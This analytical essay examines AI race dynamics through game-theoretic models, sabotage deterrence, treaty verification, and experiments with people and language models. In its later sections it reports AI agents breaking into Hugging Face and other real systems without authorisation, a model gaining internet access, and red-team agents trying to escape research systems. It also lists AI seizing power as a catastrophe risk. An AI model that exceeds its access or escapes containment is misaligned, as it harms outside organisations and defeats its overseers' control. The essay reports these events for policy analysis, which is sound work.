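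A lagging state is dangerous when it is far enough behind to expect defeat but capable enough that a gamble might succeed. If its technology hardly works, it has no reason to gamble, however hostile it is to the leader.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and the older version has a 5 per cent risk. If the newest version has a 22 per cent risk, neither state uses it, and a race with a laggard ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time. If researchers reduce that risk to 16 per cent, both states deploy their newest version immediately and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Bitter rivals are more likely to benefit from such research, because they may already be using the newest version.

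Other countries might therefore want to help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either as a general rule and suggest looking first for ways to reduce enmity. In their model, higher enmity never makes the race safer.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, because the leader can stop sharing if it catches the laggard cheating. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

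### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that is behind could also threaten to wreck the leader's project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such threats could keep the peace between AI powers, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals, so those rivals would have good reason to stop it first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the clearest activity to deter is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors.

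The idea can be modelled as a game in which state A chooses between ordinary development and a bid for dominance, and state B chooses whether to sabotage A's data centres. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops normally** | 0, 0 | −4, −2 |
| **A bids for dominance** | 10, −10 | −4, −2 |

B's threat of sabotage is believable because, if B knows that A is trying to gain dominance, B loses 2 by sabotaging A and 10 by doing nothing. If A is sure that B will find out in time, A does better not to try.

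But B has to rely on spies and satellites. If B discovers and stops a share s of all bids, a bid is worth 10(1 − s) − 4s to A, which is negative only when s is above 71 per cent.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a believable threat would deter A, because a state that halts its programme loses it just as surely as one whose rivals destroy it. If sabotage left A only 1 worse off than restraint, instead of 4, B would have to stop 91 per cent of bids. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily to protect its project and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

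Mistakes are a harder problem. B does better by sabotaging A whenever it thinks the chance of a bid is above 20 per cent. Suppose B initially puts the chance at 10 per cent, and its spies raise the alarm over 80 per cent of real bids and 20 per cent of normal projects. After an alarm, the chance of a real bid rises to 31 per cent, so B sabotages A even though A is probably innocent.

Such mistakes also weaken the threat. With these alarm rates, A loses 0.8 on average by developing normally and 1.2 by bidding for dominance. If B's spies raised false alarms over more than 30 per cent of normal projects, A would do better to bid, because restraint would bring too little safety.

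### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments will make such mistakes often. They can look for chips and data centres, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data also drive progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report it. The United States has a dozen or more laboratories to watch, some with many sites, which makes spying on them difficult. Spying on a laboratory to check its progress also looks much like stealing its secrets to the victim.

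Arnold also fears that each side will attack first because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They recommend inspections and regular talks to reduce the danger.

That point is fair but incomplete, because they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage. If wider acceptance halved B's loss from carrying out sabotage, from 2 to 1, B would attack whenever it thought a bid was more than 10 per cent likely. The threat would be easier to believe, and B would act on weaker evidence.

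Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, which is a nuclear attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, gives this as one reason deterrence works. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion is a clear enough line for AI. David Abecassis objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years.

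They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But everyone notices a blackout, whereas recursion would happen inside a company that already uses AI for part of its research. An outsider might not be able to tell when human researchers no longer contributed.

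MAIM's advocates want sabotage to start small and increase in steps, so that early attacks serve as warnings. They also want data centres built far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the victim need not know who attacked it, because the threat is to stop its project, not to punish it. But an innocent state attacked by mistake may retaliate against the wrong state if it cannot identify its attacker.

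### Is losing the race really fatal?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that superintelligence could make a nuclear power defenceless. A first strike would have to destroy nearly all the defender's weapons at once, and the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off networks. If he is right, B might lose only 4 in the table above by being behind, and it would attack only if it thought a bid was more than 50 per cent likely. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so an exaggerated fear of AI could start a war just as a justified one could.

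This suggests making it less frightening to lose the AI race, rather than making AI projects easier to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter attacks by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A July 2026 RAND study adds that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the resulting disruption.

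The two strategies are based on opposite lessons from the Cold War. In MAIM, data centres are like the cities that each side left undefended, and states should avoid protecting them in ways that alarm a rival. In the Rideout strategy, they are like missiles on submarines, which would survive a surprise attack. Which comparison fits depends on whether a rival fears an attack on its own data centres more than a breakthrough in someone else's.

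The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, proposed a cooperative approach in "AI 2040: Plan A", published in 2026. According to Semafor, the plan calls on the United States and China to agree to temporarily pause research on the most advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says the aim is to avoid the risks so that people can enjoy the growth that AI may bring. Such a pause would still need a way to detect cheating and a response that would deter it.

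### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Several researchers argue that a state which races to protect itself ends up less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this case while granting, for much of the argument, that the first country to control AGI could dominate the rest. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI systems seize power against their makers' wishes.
- The winner misuses its power.
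- Rivals start a war to prevent a defeat.
- Rapid disruptions add up until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand over control to AI that does what each of them asks.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each of the five had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent. If racing doubled each risk to 10 per cent, that chance would rise to 41 per cent. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how racing could be a bad bet even for someone who thinks each danger is unlikely.

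Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against a rival that is certain to race. They deny that China is certain to race, and they think American conduct can influence its choice. Such influence can make pacing the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A gets 5 if it races alone, 3 if both pace, 2 if both race and 1 if it paces alone. Suppose also that the rival always races if A races, and paces with probability x if A paces. Racing is then worth 2 to A and pacing is worth 1 + 2x, so A should pace if x is above one half. This requires a rival that responds in kind, either because it expects to face A again or because it would itself prefer that both paced.

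Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the narrower idea that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that the lead would not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that rules need not slow innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He adds that without safeguards, a country's own AI can supply its enemies with tools for propaganda and biological weapons.

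His figures on the gap come from a 2025 report, and the difference in practice may be larger than a small difference in test scores suggests. Amodei estimated in 2026 that the American lead could still be six to twelve months. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

If they are right, Abiri's argument is weaker, but Katzke and Futerman's point that a decisive lead invites war is stronger. But a lead that disappears within months has little benefit to justify that danger. The case for racing requires a lead that lasts long enough to be worth having and that rivals either fail to foresee or decide not to stop.

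The United States could also simply lose the race, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced officials in Washington, thinks that superintelligence will bring decisive military power and that the survival of the free world depends on who gets it first. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world requires democracies to build AGI before authoritarian states do. People who hold this view see a Chinese victory as close to a disaster, so they will accept considerable danger to prevent it.

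They also doubt that an agreement would bind both sides equally. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has often taken the benefits of trade agreements and used its power to escape enforcement, while its partners' courts apply the same agreements as law. If so, an AI treaty would restrain the United States more than China, which corresponds to the United States pacing alone in the payoff table.

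The trade record is a good reason to distrust promises, but a pause differs from a trade agreement in who can respond to a violation. An exporter hurt by a broken trade deal depends on someone else to fix it. If China broke a pause, the United States could restart its own research the same day, as long as it found out early enough.

Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when neither side knows what the other can do, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. In the sabotage game, a shorter period of suspicion would leave less time for false alarms. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Racing states also have reasons to hide their progress, so the race may speed up without becoming more open.

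A state can also use its lead to bargain. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that as Washington tightens its controls on chip exports, it could offer selected Chinese firms limited access to Anthropic's Mythos model in return for restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the model to look for weaknesses in the firms' software. This resembles the pact in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader gives the laggard knowledge as its side of the deal. *Before parity* also warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage, so a wider lead improves the leader's bargaining position but makes its rival more desperate.

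### What inspectors could count

Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Companies and armies use the same systems, so an inspector checking the military ones would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets.

One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a group that makes military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring separate hardware or a watermark that others can check. This would meet one of Jervis's two conditions for easing the security dilemma, that weapons for different purposes can be told apart. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. But the scheme would not stop a civilian laboratory from racing to superintelligence or losing control of it.

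To limit the race itself, inspectors would probably start with computing power. Training the most advanced systems takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for slowing or stopping progress, perhaps for decades. It would begin in stages, and it describes ways to find and monitor existing chips. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention using devices to verify a chip's location and AI to help inspect data centres.

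Inspectors would never count every chip, so the risk depends on how much a country could do with the ones it hid. If a forbidden training run would take three months on all of a country's chips, it would take 30 months on a hidden tenth of them. Inspectors with a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the hidden site would have a 79 per cent chance of finding it before the run ended. That would be enough to deter A in the sabotage game.

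Better algorithms would change the result. If the computing power needed for the same system halved every year, a run that began two years later would take seven and a half months on the hidden chips. Inspectors would then catch it 32 per cent of the time, and A would cheat. A limit on chips therefore becomes less reassuring each year unless inspectors get better, the limit gets stricter or the treaty also slows research on algorithms. Inspectors would find that research the hardest to detect, since a few people with a modest number of chips can do some of it.

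Verification also has to come before most of a treaty's benefits, when trust is lowest. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states will accept inspectors only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage could provide it. A treaty that located chips before it limited research would require less of each side at first. Both sides could then learn how well the inspections worked while they still had little to lose from being deceived.

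### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China announced an official dialogue on AI, which began without limits on either country's research. Talk alone could still help if the race is a stag hunt in which each side underestimates how much the other fears a disaster, provided each has some reason to believe what the other says.

Unofficial talks have gone on for much longer. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019, according to the Tsinghua center. They have published three reports on the meaning of terms. Officials will need this kind of work on definitions if they want to set red lines, because two governments cannot hold each other to a ban on fully automated AI research until they agree on how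 much human involvement would put research outside the ban.

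## Do people, companies and language models behave as the models predict?

Whether talks or treaties can slow an AI race depends on how people behave in one, which is mostly an assumption in the game-theoretic models. Researchers cannot run repeated experiments on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have watched volunteers, language models and role-players compete in simplified races. The developers' own decisions are also evidence, with higher stakes but no experimental controls.

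### A race between strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last.

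The player who was ahead at the end won £2, and tied players split it. Only a winner could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The table shows average payoffs, in units of 2 pence, for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often people made the unsafe choice from the second round onwards.

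| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Game | People's unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt | 56.4% |

If players must stick to one choice, both playing safe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above 51.5 per cent, and both playing unsafe is an equilibrium when it is below 92.1 per cent. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria at 60 and 90 per cent. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player should play safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that their rival will too. At 90 per cent, being 3 per cent sure is enough, so one would expect people to be much more careful.

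Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would act more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but people acted unsafely about 56 per cent of the time at both levels. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect how they raced. Each participant first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a large bet, but these choices did not predict how they raced.

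The researchers added the 10 per cent level after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. People acted unsafely more often at this level, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69 per cent of the people in the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference between the levels was not statistically significant in analyses that allowed for nationality and the pairing of players.

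Comparing people with the two thresholds makes them look more reckless than they were, because they could switch between safe and unsafe play during the race. Suppose two players have a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, and one is always safe. If the other is unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize instead of half, with only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. The expected payoff rises from 59 to about 99. A little unsafe play can therefore raise a player's expected payoff even at the highest risk level, unless the rival copies it and catches up. But people were unsafe in more than half of their rounds, so a winner at that level typically had about a 50 per cent chance of losing everything.

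After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players responded to each other. When a rival had just been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round more than doubled, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Tit-for-tat players would respond similarly, but more consistently.

The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to be unsafe. If position made no difference, a result at least this strong would turn up by chance about 5 per cent of the time, or 11 per cent in an analysis that left out players' first choices. After a round in which a player had been unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that players who were ahead were more likely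 to be unsafe again. This pattern and the response to rivals both came from exploratory analysis, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

The experiment also leaves out the shared disaster that most models of AI development include, since a winner's setback did not harm the rival. The results are therefore better evidence about how people respond to a competitor than about how they respond to a shared danger.

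### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People averaged 56 per cent. An evolutionary model of the game predicted 99 per cent unsafe choices at the lowest risk level, 98 per cent at the middle level and 2 per cent at the highest.

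GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. The best predictor of a person's next choice was the rival's last choice. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was its position in the race, and the rival's last choice hardly mattered.

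Claude Opus 5 came closest to the game-theoretic prediction at the extremes. It almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never did when the risk was 90 per cent. However, the language models played against copies of themselves. Two copies with the same instructions are likely to make the same choice, which removes much of the doubt about the other player that makes a stag hunt difficult.

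The language models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the models' role. Each model's instructions could include one of six descriptions of its company's executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Among the models that received all six, unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the least cautious description than with the most cautious. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to their choices.

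The researchers separately tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. It never chose unsafe development when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories with the same rules. The researchers did not give this comprehension test to the seven models they compared with people, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

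Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for executives. A researcher could make a simulated executive reckless or cautious by changing a sentence in the instructions, and the simulated race would mostly reflect that sentence. Real executives have their own money and reputations at stake, answer to boards and courts, and know their rivals' past conduct. Seven models given the same rules also behaved very differently, so the result of a simulation depends on which model the researcher picks.

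### People who play companies and governments

Intelligence Rising, an earlier source of evidence, is a role-playing exercise in which two teams usually play states and two play AI companies. In each turn, the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, in secret if they wish, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

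When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own work. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and usually needed governments to impose them, and some teams that signed one kept working in secret. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Races often ended with the losing side using force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

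Secret cheating and preventive attacks also appear in the models, but the game was likely to produce them. Its designers set the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The facilitators helped design the game and ruled on the players' moves, and the findings are based on their recollections. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

The players were also unrepresentative of decision-makers. Most groups heard of the exercise by word of mouth in circles interested in AI risk, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, a movement in which many people work on that risk. At least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge or training in the field. Such expertise probably made the players' moves more realistic, but people who have read about AI races may also act out what they have read.

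The racing that followed public research in Intelligence Rising does not refute Gan's model, in which labs have no reason to race if they publish every finding immediately. In the exercise, a company could still get ahead by making the next advance first and by hiring its rivals' researchers.

### When developers held back

In early August 2026, OpenAI paused the work on its forthcoming Astra model that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter standards caused "significant costs and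 delays" to research.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that training resumed on 1 October without a live internet connection. The company also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described these steps as "pacing the development and release of our models".

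Security problems are a simpler explanation for the pauses than the idea that the race isn't a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which no developer slows down alone. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position risks lawsuits and lost customers whatever its rivals do, so it has good reason to stop and repair its systems even if it gives no thought to a disaster that would harm everyone.

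The end of the September pause supports this explanation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training 11 days after the pause began. The reasons it gave for resuming were the repairs and tests, not its rivals' actions. If OpenAI had been pacing as part of a tacit bargain, the length of the pause would probably have depended on whether its rivals were pacing too.

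The pause was also short compared with the gap between the leading American developers, which Amodei thinks is often a few months, so OpenAI lost little of any lead it had. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost the company more than the pause did, because it gave up sales. OpenAI says it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But keeping a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow the research that leads to the next one, and in many of the game-theoretic models, research decides the race.

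Anthropic went further in some ways, with a 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run. It too had security reasons. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests. But reputation could also explain the delay. Anthropic was asking Congress to impose longer waits on everyone, and a company that wants such a law is more persuasive if it goes first. Amodei also says responsible practices help the company hire.

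### When developers loosened their rules

Other decisions look more like the effects of competition. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to say it would pause only if it had a significant lead. This closely matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

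If Anthropic means what it wrote in the policy, it would rather race than pace alone when a rival is close. That preference would rule out chicken but fit either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Anthropic's June statement about pausing if its rivals verifiably did so points to a stag hunt. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe such a statement, since it gains if they pace. Only Anthropic's conduct after its rivals had slowed down could show which game it was playing.

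Legal risk could also explain the change of policy. A company that breaks a public promise may have to defend itself in court, so its lawyers may prefer a promise with conditions. Anthropic might have dropped an unconditional pledge for that reason even without close rivals.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the revision lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk does not rise. A company worried about losing customers to a less careful rival would want such a clause. A company that cared only about public safety might want it too, because an expensive safeguard protects few people if anyone can get the same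 dangerous help elsewhere. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may have changed.

The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness at the company, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automated tests may well find as much in less time, but OpenAI may also have automated its tests because competition left it less time for them. If competition was the cause, reviews should be shortest when a rival is about to release a strong model, a pattern that automation alone would not produce.

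### What would count against the models?

OpenAI loosened some of its rules in 2025 and halted training in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh's model could explain the halt if the attack on Hugging Face raised the company's estimate of the danger above the level at which pacing becomes worthwhile. But nobody outside the company knew its estimate before the attack, so the model could also have explained a decision to keep training, on the assumption that the estimate had not risen enough.

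Knowing the payoffs would not always be enough to test a model. If the race is a stag hunt, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, so neither would count against the model. An observer would also need to know what each developer expected the other to do. A survey of executives might help, but they have reasons to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

A company or government may not have a single, stable set of payoffs. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools to slow AI development, while their employers kept building more capable systems. In Intelligence Rising, American policy often changed after an election. Staff may also start a pause under a safety rule, without the company's leaders choosing it as a move against a rival. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to stop suspicious activity if they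 cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false.

The risk of disaster is even harder to observe. Roussel and colleagues take their figures from surveys, and Gan takes his from a scenario. A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about which figures are right. The chance of getting through three years safely would be 75 per cent if the true risk were 9 per cent a year, and 97 per cent if it were 1 per cent. Yet developers might race at one level of risk and pace at the other.

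The models are easier to test when they predict whether something will rise or fall than when they predict its level. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that a leader will take fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. An observer could record how long each developer tested its AI systems, how much computing power it used for safety and how far ahead it was at the time. If developers regularly tested for longer as their leads shrank, that would count against the model, unless something else had made them more worried about the danger.

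The models also differ on what a developer will do if it falls behind. In the patent races of Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a firm that is far enough behind gives up. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard may gamble on an unsafe system. Evidence of how laggards behave could therefore support one model over the other.

Researchers would have to write down such predictions in advance, as Fernández Domingos and Han did, and say what result would count as a failure. They would also need information that developers now keep private, which embedded evaluators might be able to collect. Even then, they would have only a handful of leading developers to study. An event like the attack on Hugging Face can affect all of them at once, so it is hard to separate their responses to each other from their responses to the event.
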